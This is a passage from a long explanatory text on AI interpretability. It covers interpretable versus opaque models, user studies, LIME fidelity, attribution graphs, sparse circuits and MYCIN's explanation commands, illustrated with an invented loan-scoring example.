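| Linear regression | 13 weights | 141.9 |
| EBM without pairs | 13 curves | 99.8 |
| BAM | 15 maps | 66.0 |
| EBM with pairs | 13 curves and up to 65 maps | 49.4 |
| Better of XGBoost and a neural network | too complex to read as a whole | 40.6 |

EBM with pairs comes fairly close to the best opaque model here, but few people could hold 78 charts in mind, so it hardly passes the simulatability test. Much of the dispute about accuracy is about models of this kind, which have readable parts but are too large to follow as a whole. The figures have some weaknesses, since Koike was testing his own invention and ran most of the competing models with default settings, which may understate their performance.

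Billa and colleagues compared 16 interpretable methods on 216 datasets. They limited trees to six levels, because deeper ones could have hundreds or thousands of nodes. On the 137 regression datasets, EBM and symbolic regression (which searches for a formula that fits the data) did best, and linear models did worst. On the 79 classification datasets, EBM had a slight advantage, but most methods' results overlapped. So for a yes-or-no decision such as whether to approve a loan, the choice among the simpler interpretable models may make little difference to performance. Methods that explicitly aim for sparse models took significantly longer to train.

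All of these measurements concern tabular data. *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026) similarly concludes that additive models remain competitive with neural networks on such data, particularly when datasets are small, but lose accuracy when the outcome depends on combinations of many features. Images are the extreme case, because a single pixel means nothing without its neighbours. Rudin and her co-authors maintain that interpretable models can solve even the hardest computer vision benchmarks, but they mean neural networks designed to show part of their reasoning, which nobody could work through by hand.

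### Whether people make better use of a visible model

Rudin's practical argument depends on the assumption that people who can see how a model works will notice when it goes wrong. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018), Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues tested this in four experiments with 3,800 people recruited online. They published their hypotheses before collecting the data.

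Participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with the help of a linear model. Some saw a model with two features, bathrooms and floor area, and others saw one with eight. Half of each group saw the model's weights, and the other half saw only its predictions. Another group had no model. The researchers chose the apartments so that, after rounding, both models predicted the same price for every ordinary apartment. Any difference between the groups that had a model therefore came from how it was presented.

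In the first experiment, 1,250 people assessed ten ordinary apartments and then two odd ones. For each apartment, those with a model guessed what it would predict, saw the prediction and then gave their own estimate of the price. People who saw the two-feature model's weights were clearly the best at guessing its predictions. Those who saw all eight weights were the worst, even compared with people who saw no weights. The researchers had not planned this last comparison, but the same pattern appeared in the second experiment. Eight features seem to be enough to make a linear model hard for lay people to simulate in their heads.

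Seeing a simple model did not make people follow it more closely. On the ordinary apartments, people who saw the two-feature model's weights strayed as far from its predictions as people with the hidden eight-feature model strayed from that model's predictions. Both groups would have done better on average if they had copied their model.

The experiment used the odd apartments to test whether people could catch the model's mistakes. The model added $350,000 for each bathroom regardless of the number of bedrooms, so it greatly overvalued an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. People who could see the weights corrected this error less than people who could not (p = 0.003). For a less extreme apartment with two bathrooms, the two groups deviated from the model by similar amounts.

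The second experiment repeated the first with 750 new participants and prices scaled down to typical American levels, and the main results were the same. In the third, 1,000 participants estimated every price themselves before they encountered the model. This time, those who later saw the weights were no worse at correcting its mistakes. The researchers suspected that a display full of numbers had distracted people from the strange layout in the earlier experiments, and that making their own estimates first had prevented this.

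The fourth experiment tested the idea of distraction with 800 people and only the two-feature model. Half saw a warning that an apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. Without the warning, visible weights again made people worse at correcting the model (p < 0.001 for both odd apartments). With the warning, there was no significant difference. People in this experiment weren't asked to guess the model's prediction, so the harm in the earlier experiments can't have come only from people sticking to the high price they had just guessed.

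These results come from one research team, one kind of model and one familiar task, and the participants were lay people with nothing at stake. A credit analyst who uses the same formula every day might do better. Still, the results show that people can follow a model's arithmetic without noticing when it gives a silly answer. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues easily found the weakness by reading the weights, which showed that the model would overvalue extra bathrooms. They then designed the three-bathroom apartment around it.

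## Partially interpretable models and partial explanations

A developer who finds a fully interpretable model too inaccurate can still keep part of the model readable. Gunning and colleagues call a model partially interpretable if it reveals important pieces of its reasoning. In the same paragraph, Gunning and colleagues mention constraints that a model can obey and explanations that are themselves partial, such as saliency maps. These are easy to confuse, but they let a recipient conclude different things:

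- A partially interpretable model has parts that the recipient can read directly. She knows exactly what those parts do, but they may not be enough to determine the output.
- A constrained model may be opaque throughout but have a known property, such as a score that never falls when income rises. She can rule out certain behaviour for every possible applicant without knowing how the model calculates any score.
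- A partial explanation leaves out or approximates some of what a model does. What she can conclude depends on how well it matches the model, which she usually can't check for herself.

### A readable formula with an opaque correction

Suppose the invented bank adds a neural network to its loan formula. The network adjusts the score based on the applicant's card transactions, and the program limits the adjustment to 8 points up or down. The pass mark is still 70.

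The refused applicant gets 50 from the formula, so her final score is between 42 and 58, and the bank refuses her whatever the network does. A man who gets 66 from the formula could have a final score anywhere from 58 to 74, so the formula alone does not determine whether the bank refuses him.

| Applicant | Formula score | Possible final score | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refused applicant | 50 | 42 to 58 | refusal |
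| Man with 66 points | 66 | 58 to 74 | depends on the network |
| Refused applicant two years ago | 76 | 68 to 84 | depends on the network |
| Her approved friend | 89 | 81 to 97 | approval |

In general, the formula settles every case below 62 and every case from 78 upwards.

The correction also changes what the bank can promise her. Under the formula alone, an income of €4,000 or fifteen years at her address would have brought her to exactly 70 points, but the network's correction could now lower that to 62. Of the three changes, only having no missed payments now guarantees the loan, because it would give her 80 points before the correction and at least 72 after it.

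In the applicant's case, the explanation "The formula gives you 50 points, the network can add at most 8, and you need 70" leaves out everything about how the network works, but it is exactly true and shows why no correction could have changed the result. This is a counterexample to Mattioli and colleagues' argument that an explanation people can understand must leave out so much that it is only approximately correct.

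Other questions about the same model remain open. If the network also uses income, the formula's 10 points per €1,000 are not the whole effect of income. An auditor may also want to know whether the bank treats two groups of applicants alike. Suppose the network always subtracted 8 points from one group and added 8 to the other. The first group would then need 78 points from the formula and the second only 62, but the auditor could not see this from the formula.

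All of these guarantees depend on the program enforcing the limit. If the bank had only observed that past corrections stayed within 8 points, the next one might be 12.

### Sending only the hard cases to an opaque model

Another type of hybrid uses rules for easy cases and an opaque model for the rest. The bank might refuse anyone with four or more missed payments, approve anyone with no missed payments and an income above €3,500, and use a neural network for everyone else. Applicants covered by a rule get a complete explanation of the decision, while the others learn only that neither rule applied.

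The share of cases that the rules decide can be a misleading measure of how interpretable such a model is. Suppose that out of 1,000 applicants the rules approve 500 and refuse 100, and the network approves 200 and refuses 200. The rules decide 60% of all cases but only a third of the refusals, and refused applicants are the people most likely to ask for an explanation. The bank could add rules to cover more refusals, but it would then be applying simple rules to borderline cases that it had given to the network because they were hard.

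### Concept bottlenecks and leakage

A concept bottleneck model has two stages. In the first, a neural network converts raw data, such as a knee X-ray, into estimates of concepts that people defined in advance, such as bone spurs or a narrowed joint. The second stage, often a weighted sum, calculates the output from those estimates alone. Developers need training examples labelled with both the concepts and the outcome.

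A doctor can read the second stage and correct its inputs. If the first stage estimates that bone spurs are present and she sees none, she can set that estimate to zero and get a new output. But she can't see how the first stage produced the estimate.

The concept estimates may also carry information that their names do not suggest, a problem known as leakage. Suppose a lender's model has a concept called "stable employment", worth up to 50 points. The first stage gives people from one neighbourhood an estimate of 0.6 and people from another 0.8, although their jobs are equally stable. The difference of 0.2 gives the second group 10 more points. A loan officer reading the second stage would attribute those points to employment, although they reflect where people live.

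Leakage is most likely when developers train both stages together, because the first stage can then improve the final predictions by passing on any useful information. Rounding each estimate to yes or no limits how much information a single concept can carry, but ten such concepts can still form 1,024 different patterns. An auditor can test for leakage by taking applicants whose jobs really are equally stable and checking whether the model's estimates still predict their neighbourhood.

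### Models that obey a constraint

Gunning and colleagues' main example of a constraint is monotonicity. A model is monotonic in income if, for any two applicants who differ only in income, the one with the higher income never scores lower. In a model made of decision trees, the training program can enforce this by rejecting any split that gives the higher-income branch a lower value, and by limiting later splits so they can't reverse the order. In a neural network, developers can enforce it by forbidding negative weights on every path from income to the output, provided that each neuron's response never falls as its input rises.

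Suppose a lender scores applicants on income, missed payments and years at their address, using a model that is opaque but monotonic. More income or more years at the address never lowers the score, and more missed payments never raise it. If the model refuses an applicant, it must also refuse anyone who earns no more than she does, has missed at least as many payments and has spent no more years at their address. If she learned that the lender had approved such a person, she would know something was wrong without seeing the model.

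However, she would not know how much more she has to earn, and the guarantee holds only if everything else stays the same. Suppose a job in another city would pay her an extra €1,000 a month. Under the original loan formula, she would gain 10 points for income and lose 10 because her years at her address would drop from five to zero. With the opaque model, she couldn't tell whether moving would help or hurt her.

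A constraint alone doesn't make a model even partially interpretable, since a network with a billion parameters can be monotonic in income and still be a black box in every other respect. A constraint can also be wrong. Very low and very high blood pressure are both dangerous, so a medical model forced to be monotonic in blood pressure would misestimate the risk for some patients.

### Fitting a simple model around one case

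To approximate an opaque model f near a single case, LIME uses altered copies of the case, each written z, and chooses the simple model g that minimises

Σ π(z) × (f(z) − g(z))² + Ω(g)

Here π(z) is a weight that shrinks as the copy gets further from the original case, and Ω(g) is a penalty for the complexity of g. In practice, the user often just limits its number of features.

A common measure of fidelity, meaning how closely g matches f, is the weighted R²:

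R² = 1 − (weighted squared error of g) / (weighted variance of the outputs of f)

A value of 1 means that g reproduces the opaque model's outputs on the copies perfectly, and 0 means that g does no better than always predicting the average of those outputs.

Suppose an opaque model gives one applicant 10 points for every €1,000 of monthly income up to €2,500, plus 40 points for his other features. He earns €2,000 and scores 60, but he needs 70 to get the loan. If all the copies have incomes between €1,600 and €2,400, the simple model finds 10 points per €1,000 and its R² is exactly 1. He can't score more than 65 however much he earns, but he would naturally conclude from the simple model that an income of €3,000 would get him the loan.

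Suppose instead that the copies have incomes of €1,000, €2,000, €3,000 and €4,000, with equal weight. Their scores are 50, 60, 65 and 65, and the best straight line is 47.5 + 5 × income (in thousands of euros), with an R² of 0.83. The apparent effect of income has halved, and the line still wrongly predicts that he would pass, now with an income of €4,500. A fidelity score therefore means little unless the recipient also knows which region it covers.

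The copies may be unrealistic, because altering features separately can produce combinations that no real applicant has. High fidelity on such copies doesn't guarantee high fidelity on real applicants. In *GFGE*, a general framework for explanation methods, Zhong (2026) suggests recording the sources, assumptions and limitations behind each explanatory claim. For LIME, this record could include the region and the fidelity score. Before a lender tells someone that €3,000 would be enough, it should still run the original model with that income.

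### Attribution graphs

The individual neurons of a large language model are hard to interpret because they often respond to several unrelated things. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) therefore trained a second network, called a cross-layer transcoder, to imitate the model's MLP layers, which process information at each position in a text. The transcoder consists of features that are mostly inactive and often correspond to a recognisable concept, such as Texas.

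Replacing a model's MLP layers with the transcoder produces a replacement model. For an 18-layer research model, the replacement model with the largest transcoder predicted the same next token (a word or part of a word) as the original on 50% of test prompts. To leave out trivial predictions, Ameisen and colleagues tested only prompts where the original model predicted the correct token with less than 80% confidence.

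To study a particular prompt, researchers add error terms that correct the transcoder's mistakes. They also copy the original model's attention patterns, which determine how much each position draws on earlier ones. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) explains that the resulting local replacement model behaves identically to the original only on the given input. The error terms and copied attention patterns guarantee this match, so it is not evidence that the two models work in the same way.

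An attribution graph is a diagram of the local replacement model. Its nodes are the prompt's tokens, the active internal features, the error terms and the possible outputs, and each link shows the direct effect of one node on another. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) used such graphs to study Claude 3.5 Haiku in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. When the model had to name the capital of the state containing Dallas, the graph showed a path from Dallas to Texas to Austin, alongside a more direct one. When they suppressed the Texas features in the original model and activated features for California, it answered "Sacramento". This experiment is better evidence of an intermediate step than the graph alone, because it changed the original model's behaviour.

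### How much of the computation a graph covers

Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) claims only that attribution graphs "(partially) reveal" a model's steps. The error terms make it possible to measure how partial a graph is, because nobody can interpret them. Researchers use two scores:

- The replacement score is the share of influence on the output that can be traced all the way back to the prompt without passing through an error term.
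- The completeness score gives partial credit. It takes the share of each node's direct input that does not come from error terms, and averages these shares, giving more weight to nodes with more influence on the output.

For example, suppose that the output gets 80% of its input from one internal feature and 20% from an error term, and that the feature gets 75% of its input from the prompt and 25% from another error term. The replacement score is 0.8 × 0.75 = 0.6. The completeness score is an average of 0.8 and 0.75, so it lies between them.

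In *Cross-Layer TopK*, Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured both scores on Qwen3-8B-Base, an openly available language model. Their transcoder averaged 0.617 for replacement and 0.902 for completeness over 100 prompts. This is a small improvement over their version of the older type of transcoder that Ameisen and colleagues used, which averaged 0.589 and 0.897 on the same prompts.

The new transcoder still left 27% of the variation in the MLP layers' outputs unexplained. Zhuo and colleagues found that doubling the number of internal features reduces this share by about 11%. If that trend continued beyond the fourfold range they tested, halving the unexplained share would take about 76 times as many features.

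Replacement scores leave out how the attention patterns arose, so a score of 0.617 does not mean that the graphs explain 62% of the model's behaviour. Ameisen and colleagues give the example of a multiple-choice question about the year World War II ended. Their graph for the answer "B" shows that the model drew on the text after "(B)", but not how it recognised 1945 as the correct year. They say this limitation makes their graphs "essentially useless" in many cases.

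Zhuo and colleagues' choice of prompts probably also inflates the scores. They used only prompts that the model completed correctly, and excluded those where the correct token had already appeared. This rules out cases like a text that mentions "Aunt Sally" and later stops at "Aunt", where the model only has to copy "Sally". Ameisen and colleagues found that their graph could not explain how Claude 3.5 Haiku determined which name to copy. The averages therefore exclude a type of case in which the method is known to fail, as well as the model's mistakes.

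People also need graphs small enough to read. Ameisen and colleagues remove the least influential nodes and count them as errors when they recalculate the scores. For one prompt about an acronym, they got these results:

| Nodes kept | Completeness score |
|---|---|
| 236 | 0.87 |
| 137 | 0.83 |
| 55 (default setting) | 0.70 |
| 27 | 0.58 |

*ADAG* (2026), which automates the tracing and then describes groups of neurons in ordinary language, likewise keeps only neurons above a chosen threshold of influence. A graph's scope also limits how much it explains. *DifFRACT* (2026) applies circuit tracing to image generators, where each graph explains a single internal feature at one position and one step of the process. Even a graph with a perfect score would explain very little of how the system made the picture.

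Lindsey and colleagues estimate coverage more informally. They found the graphs satisfying for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they say that even their successful cases capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. The estimate is subjective, but it reflects failures that the scores miss.

### Whether the graph shows the original model's steps

A graph with no error terms could still be wrong, because the transcoder might reach the right outputs by a different route from the original model. Ameisen and colleagues tested this by changing internal features and comparing the effects in the local replacement model and the original. One layer later, the effects pointed in similar directions (a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 is perfect agreement), but the differences grew considerably over further layers.

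Cross-layer transcoders are especially likely to leave out intermediate steps of a model's computation, because each feature can contribute directly to every later layer. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* demonstrates this in a toy model whose true computation is known. The transcoder represented a chain of several steps as a sum of one-step effects, which matched the toy model's behaviour but hid how the model worked.

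Ameisen and colleagues had noticed a possible example in a language model. For a prompt about Copenhagen, transcoders trained separately for each layer produced a chain of seven steps, all about Copenhagen. The cross-layer transcoder collapsed this chain into features in the first layer. The shorter graph is easier to read, but it is less faithful if the original model uses the chain. The number of steps in a graph may therefore differ from the number the model took.

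### Training networks with fewer connections

Developers can train a network that is easier to interpret, instead of interpreting an ordinary network through a substitute. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained language models on Python code while forcing most of the weights to be zero. In the sparsest models, about one weight in a thousand was nonzero, so each neuron had few connections to follow.

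They tested the models on 20 simple tasks, such as deciding whether to close a string with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit, or set of connected parts, that could still do the task when the rest of the network was frozen at its average activity. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models with comparable overall performance. Disabling only the circuit severely damaged performance, so the circuits were necessary as well as sufficient for the tasks.

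The circuit for quotation marks has nine connections. One neuron detects a quotation mark, and another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. An attention head then finds the opening mark and copies its type. However, the circuit's main components have 41 connections to the rest of the network, and most of their connections play no part in this task. Even a complete explanation of how the model does the task therefore explains only part of what these components do.

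Gao and colleagues also used a circuit to predict a mistake. One model judged how deeply lists were nested by averaging a signal from opening brackets over the preceding text. They reasoned that a long list would dilute the signal, and the model did fail on longer lists, as did ordinary models of similar ability. Correctly predicting behavior on new inputs is stronger evidence for a circuit than fitting the cases used to find it.

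But we can't estimate from 20 hand-picked tasks what share of a model's behaviour people could understand this way. Gao and colleagues interpreted only three circuits by hand, choosing ones that looked simple and spending about a day on each. They also say weight-sparse models are extremely inefficient to train and run, and are unlikely ever to match the most capable models.

In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) tried to measure coverage without choosing tasks first. They sampled nonzero weights from the MLP layers and set each one to zero to find where in a text it mattered. A language model then proposed rules describing those places, such as "after an opening quotation mark". To test a rule, they restored the weight only where the rule applied and measured how much of the lost performance came back.

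Suppose removing a weight increases the model's error by 0.010. Restoring it only where the rule applies reduces the increase to 0.002, so the rule recovers 80% of the effect. Restoring it everywhere else instead leaves an increase of 0.009, so those places account for 10%. This rule passes, since the thresholds were at least 75% for the rule and at most 25% for the other places. A rule also had to apply to no more than half of the text, because one that applied everywhere would recover the whole effect.

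| Model | Weights that passed on one new text | Weights that passed reliably on ten new texts |
|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues' sparse model | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Second sparse model | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Ordinary version of the second model | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m, an ordinary model | 5.0% | 0.4% |

Sparse training clearly helps, but even in the sparse models, most nonzero weights fail the stricter test. Passing the test shows only that someone can describe when a weight matters, such as "after an opening quotation mark", not what the weight contributes there.

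## Why a result occurred and how it was obtained

Circuits and attribution graphs describe steps inside a model. An engineer repairing the model may care mainly about these steps, but a refused applicant who asks the bank "Why?" may not. Three terms distinguish such requests. A why-explanation gives the reasons or causes that show why this result was to be expected rather than another. A how-explanation gives the steps by which the system arrived at the result. A justification gives grounds for believing that the result is correct or acceptable, whether or not the system used them.

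The wording of a question often doesn't show whether someone wants to know why a result occurred or how it was obtained. *Explanation as a Topic of AI Research*, a retrospective on MYCIN, reports that a simple question could mean four or five different things, depending on what the user knew, what information was available about the patient and what the conversation had already covered.

### Seven readings of the same refusal

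Suppose the applicant's employer cut her hours last year. Suppose also that the bank fitted its formula to past loans, in which borrowers with missed payments had failed to repay more often than others. The bank could then answer her in at least seven ways.

| Question | What she may want to know | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Why? | The cause in the world | Her employer cut her hours, so she missed two payments. |
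| Why? | The input that tipped the model | The two missed payments. With none, she would have scored 80. |
| Why? | The grounds for a rule | A missed payment costs 15 points because borrowers who missed payments defaulted more often. |
| Why? | The designer's aim | The bank set the pass mark at 70 to limit its losses. |
| How? | The steps in this case | 50 + 20 − 30 + 10 = 50, which is below 70. |
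| How? | The general procedure | The program applies one formula to everyone and refuses anyone who scores below 70. |
| How? | The training | The bank chose the weights that best fitted its past loans. |

All seven answers can be true together, but some can be false while others remain true. If a clerk entered the two missed payments by mistake, the arithmetic still correctly describes how the bank got 50, and the missed payments are still the input that decided the model's result. But the story about her hours no longer explains anything, and the refusal is unjustified. If a manager had picked the weights by judgement, only the answers about training and the grounds for the rule would change.

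When a model is a small formula, an applicant can work out from its steps which input decided the result, so explaining how the result was obtained is easy to confuse with explaining why it occurred. The difference is clearer in a large network, where a counterfactual explanation can identify such an input without describing any calculations.

*Defining Explainable AI for Requirements Analysis* (Sheh and Monteath, 2018) distinguished explanations of how a model used the attributes of a case from explanations that also cover how training produced the model. It found that researchers at the time largely ignored the second kind. In its example, a military system mistakes a turtle for a weapon. A saliency map may show which part of the image was responsible, but the people in charge would also want to know what in the training led to the error, because that may suggest where the system will make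 it again.

### MYCIN's WHY and HOW commands

MYCIN's developers began with a debugging tool. When the program asked the doctor a question, a command called RULE displayed the rule that had prompted it. Randall Davis renamed this command WHY, extended it and added another called HOW.

MYCIN works backwards from a goal, such as identifying the organism behind an infection. To find out whether a rule applies, it checks the rule's conditions, and checking a condition can become a new goal with its own rules. The program records these goals and rules as a tree. Scott, Clancey and colleagues explain in *Methods for Generating Explanations* that the WHY command moves up the tree from the current question to the goal it serves, while the HOW command moves down from a conclusion to whatever supports it. In one session, a doctor used HOW to ask about the result of a gram stain, a laboratory test that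 sorts bacteria into two groups. The program answered that the doctor had supplied the result himself.

A longer example comes from Clancey, in *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring*. The patient has meningitis, and MYCIN asks whether he is a "compromised host", meaning someone with weakened defences against infection. Before answering, the doctor types WHY three times and gets three replies:

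1. The answer will help determine whether the patient is immunosuppressed. By Rule 343, a patient who is not a compromised host is definitely not immunosuppressed.
2. That will help determine whether he has received corticosteroids. By Rule 395, a patient who is not immunosuppressed has definitely not received them.
3. That will help identify the organism. By Rule 543, if the meningitis is bacterial, the evidence is only circumstantial and the patient is receiving corticosteroids, then there is some evidence for *E. coli* (0.4) and two other kinds of bacteria.

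The doctor then answers no. MYCIN infers that the patient has not received steroids, so Rule 543 does not apply. If the doctor later asks how MYCIN reached that conclusion, it cites Rule 395.

By the definitions above, even the replies to WHY are how-explanations. Clancey reports that the program translated WHY into a question about which of its rules the goal appears in and what that rule draws a conclusion about. The replies are faithful, and they are useful to a doctor who wants to know what depends on her answer. But typing WHY, even repeatedly, will not tell a doctor why steroids point to *E. coli*. Clancey explains that steroids weaken the immune response and so let bacteria that normally live in the body cause an infection.

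According to Clancey, figures like 0.4 also generally combine a judgement of probability with a judgement of costs and benefits, including how important it is to consider a diagnosis when choosing treatment. A doctor who reads 0.4 as a 40% chance would therefore misunderstand it, even though the program reported it correctly.

### Reasons that were not in the rules

Clancey noticed gaps in MYCIN's rules when he tried to use them to teach medical students. One rule prevents the program from prescribing the antibiotic tetracycline to children under eight, but it does not include the reason. The drug binds in growing bone and permanently discolours children's teeth.

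A trace can show that MYCIN rejected tetracycline because the patient was six. This is a complete account of the program's step, but it leaves out the reason for the rule, which is to protect the child's teeth from staining. If a six-year-old has a dangerous infection and no other drug is likely to work, a doctor who knows that reason can reasonably consider breaking the rule. If the doctor knew only the rule, they couldn't tell whether the harm from breaking it would be cosmetic or fatal.

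Clancey found that physicians often could not say why the rules they followed were correct, or could do so only slowly and tentatively. The intermediate steps are the same from one patient to the next, so an experienced doctor doesn't need to go through them each time. Clancey also gives an example of a step that has no medical reason. MYCIN tries the rules for a goal in numerical order, and their numbers depend only on when somebody entered them. If it asks about alcoholism before steroids, the true explanation may be that the rule about alcoholism has a lower number.

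Clancey doubted that writing the missing causes into the rules, so that the same trace answered both questions, would work well for diagnosis. Doctors usually can't confirm each stage of an infection directly, such as the route a bacterium took to the brain, and often infer the route from the diagnosis instead. Experts therefore go straight from symptoms to likely causes, then use the causal story to check that everything fits. A program that worked through the full story every time would be easier to learn from but less efficient at ordinary cases.

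Clancey wrote a separate program to explain MYCIN's 40 diagnostic rules for bacterial meningitis by restating the conditions of each rule as stages of an infection. For a rule linking alcoholism to a bacterium found in the mouth and throat, the program explained that an alcoholic patient may inhale secretions carrying the organism into the lungs, and has weaker defences. This helps a student understand why the rule makes sense, although MYCIN did not reason about inhaled secretions when it applied the rule.

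How much of the causal explanation to give depends on the student. Clancey points out that the explanation of the tetracycline rule could continue into the chemistry of bonding, but most people are satisfied once they hear about the teeth. An explanation can be useful even if it is false. Medical students learned that bacteria "eat glucose", which helped them remember that low glucose in the fluid around the brain and spinal cord is a sign of bacterial meningitis. Research has since discredited this explanation. It still works as a memory aid, but a student who used it to predict the effect of a new treatment could get the prediction wrong.

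### Explanations built apart from the system's reasoning

Clancey's program added reasons to MYCIN's rules. Other researchers were willing to depart further from the system's own steps. Wick and Thompson (1992), in *Reconstructive expert system explanation*, argued that existing explanation facilities suited the knowledge engineers who maintained a system far better than its end users, because the explanations were little more than traces. They thought an effective explanation often has to reorganise the line of reasoning substantially and add other information to support the result.

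*Explanation as a Primary Task in Problem Solving* (Wick, 1994) describes an expert system that solves a problem in its own way and a separate program that then explains the solution. The second program takes some elements of the expert system's reasoning and looks for plausible connections between them, using sources such as textbook knowledge that the expert system may not have used. Wick calls the original steps the line of reasoning and the new account the line of explanation. He compares this to human experts who can't remember every detail of how they solved a problem and piece together an account from what they do remember.

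When an explanation doesn't have to follow the system's own method, engineers can choose the method that solves the problem best, even if users wouldn't understand it. If the method is too complicated for a particular user, the explanation can follow a simpler route to the same result. Wick adds that trying to justify a rule the system learned from experience might reveal exceptions it had missed.

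An explanation that gives a good reason for a result can be unfaithful to how the system obtained it. Suppose the bank gives a separate program the refused applicant's file and the result, and asks for an explanation that an ordinary customer would understand. The program finds the standard lending principle that repayments should not take up too much of a borrower's income, and reports that hers would take 45%. This may be a sensible reason to refuse the loan, but the bank's formula does not include the size of the loan. If she applies for half the amount, her score will still be 50 and the bank will refuse her again.

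In a 2017 survey of machine learning, Or Biran and Courtenay Cotton described this difference as one between explanation and justification. A justification shows why a decision is a good one, whether or not it explains how the system made it. Developers can therefore provide justifications even for models that nobody can interpret. The statement about the 45% is a justification, and it does harm only because the applicant thinks it is why the formula produced a refusal. Conversely, when the clerical error causes the refusal, the bank can explain the decision faithfully but cannot justify it.

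Other writers use these words differently. Clancey treats "explain" and "justify" as synonyms. Sheh and Monteath use "justification" for any explanation of a specific decision or group of decisions, as opposed to one that teaches people about the system more generally. Anyone buying an explanation tool for its justifications should therefore check which kind it provides.

Sheh and Monteath call an account that comes from outside the decision process a "post-hoc rationalisation". They warn that many such accounts can fit the same decisions, although only one account matches the process that produced them, and that users may be unable to tell the difference. They consider it vital to know which kind of account one has when correcting faults, predicting the behaviour of critical systems or holding people accountable.

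They are more relaxed about explaining a service robot's surprising behaviour, and say it may be better to choose an explanation the user will understand or accept over a true one, provided it fits what the robot does in the situations where people are likely to see it. This is harder to defend than it sounds, because a user who hears a plausible story about why the robot took a long route will use it to predict what the robot does next. The story might fit every trip so far and still fail the first time a corridor is closed. If the robot's maker knows that the story is a simplification, they can easily say so.

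An explanation can also reorganise the reasoning without inventing a new route to the result. In *A New Approach to Expert System Explanations* (1998), Barzilay, McCullough and colleagues objected that Wick's method has to repeat much of the expert system's reasoning. They also had doubts about a rival approach, in which developers record the reasons for each rule in a more abstract form and generate the rules from that record. Developers had been slow to adopt it because the extra work seemed to do little for the system's performance.

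In their alternative, a second person, a communication engineer, designs a separate model of the subject just for explanations. The expert system fills in this model while it reasons. They built an example for a program that advises software engineers on security. One of the program's internal relations connects five things, including a defence, its location and the damage it prevents. The model for explanations contains only relations between pairs, such as "this defence prevents this damage", which they consider closer to how people think. From these pairs, the program can explain in readable terms that a site needs certain security measures because they prevent illegal logins, which could let someone modify a data file and so substitute false data.

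The order and wording of this account differ from the program's steps, but its facts come from the run that produced the advice. This account is a better compromise for the applicant than the statement about the 45%. It still depends on the communication engineer, because the explanations may describe the old system if somebody changes the rules without updating the second model.

### Assigning questions to stakeholders

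If engineers need traces and end users need something else, perhaps one could list who needs which kind of answer. In *Solving the Black Box Problem*, Zednik (2019) attempts this using three levels of analysis that the neuroscientist David Marr proposed for studying minds and brains. The computational level concerns what a system does and why, the algorithmic level concerns how it does it, and the implementational level concerns where in the hardware this happens.

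Zednik defines four kinds of question. The answer to a what-question is the function *f* that maps the system's input states to its output states. The answer to a why-question describes the relationship *f′* between the corresponding things in the world, and whether *f* tracks it. In lending, *f* turns the numbers in an applicant's file into a risk score, and *f′* is the connection between, for example, people's income and their risk of not repaying. The answer to a how-question identifies the intermediate states between input and output, and the answer to a where-question identifies the physical components that carry them.

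He then assigns these questions to the people involved with a loan system. For each person, the right-hand column below adds a question that he doesn't assign to them but that they might also need to ask.

| Person | Zednik's assignment | Another question they may have |
|---|---|---|
| Clerk who enters the data | what | why a correct entry gives an absurd score |
| Officer who decides on the loan | why | what the score would be with a corrected file |
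| Applicant | why | what score a higher income would give her |
| Auditor | why | how the model uses information about neighbourhoods |
| Developer | how and where | why the model fails on new cases |

The assignment suits people doing their ordinary work. The clerk needs to know the format for a date of birth, and the officer needs to know that a risk value of 0.794 is high. Neither has to look inside the model. Zednik rightly concludes that, for several of these people, making a system transparent means looking at the world it deals with rather than into the system.

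Matching each kind of question to one kind of recipient works less well when something goes wrong. Zednik retells a story, probably apocryphal, about a neural network trained to distinguish friendly from enemy tanks. All the photographs of friendly tanks came from sunny days and all those of enemy tanks from cloudy ones, so the network had learned to recognise the weather. To discover this, a developer has to ask whether the network tracks the right thing in the world, which is a why-question. An auditor may need to look inside a model. When the lender's estimate of "stable employment" also encoded where people lived, the final scores alone would not show which part of the model was responsible.

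Zednik admits several exceptions. Developers can use saliency maps to decide what to change about a system's overall behaviour. Applicants and the officials who regulate data exports may want to know in which country a company stores the applicants' data, which is a where-question. Zednik also acknowledges that two people in the same role may need different explanations because their knowledge or preferences differ, but he does not examine this.

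The applicant's row has a deeper problem, which is that Zednik's "why" covers two kinds of answer. She probably wants to know which facts about her led to the refusal, and Zednik gives low income as an example of an answer. But a lender could truthfully tell her that low income reduced her score even if income had nothing to do with repayment. That answer describes *f* in everyday words. Showing that *f* matches a real pattern among borrowers is a further step, and it comes closer to a justification. A right to ask why doesn't determine which of these she gets.

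The scheme is therefore useful as a list of questions to consider for each recipient. Using it to decide which answers to withhold would leave recipients without information just when they had found a problem.

### Experiments on kinds of answer

Wick and Thompson's claim was about engineers and end users. Experimenters have mostly studied the narrower question of how different kinds of answers affect people who did not build the system.

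In an early controlled study, published in 2009, Brian Lim, Anind Dey and Daniel Avrahami tested how well more than 200 participants understood context-aware systems, which act on data they sense about a user's situation. Participants saw examples of a system's operation, and some also got one of four types of explanation: why it had produced an output, why it had not produced another, how to get a given output, or what it would do if the inputs changed. Explanations of why the system had behaved as it did led to better understanding and more trust. Explanations of why it had not behaved in some other way led to lower understanding, although people still performed adequately.

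The study measured understanding of the system, which is only one of the things people want from an explanation, so its finding need not conflict with the view that people want to know why they got one result rather than another. The refused applicant mainly wants to know what is keeping her from getting a loan. A why-not answer could serve her well even if it taught her less about how the formula treats other people.

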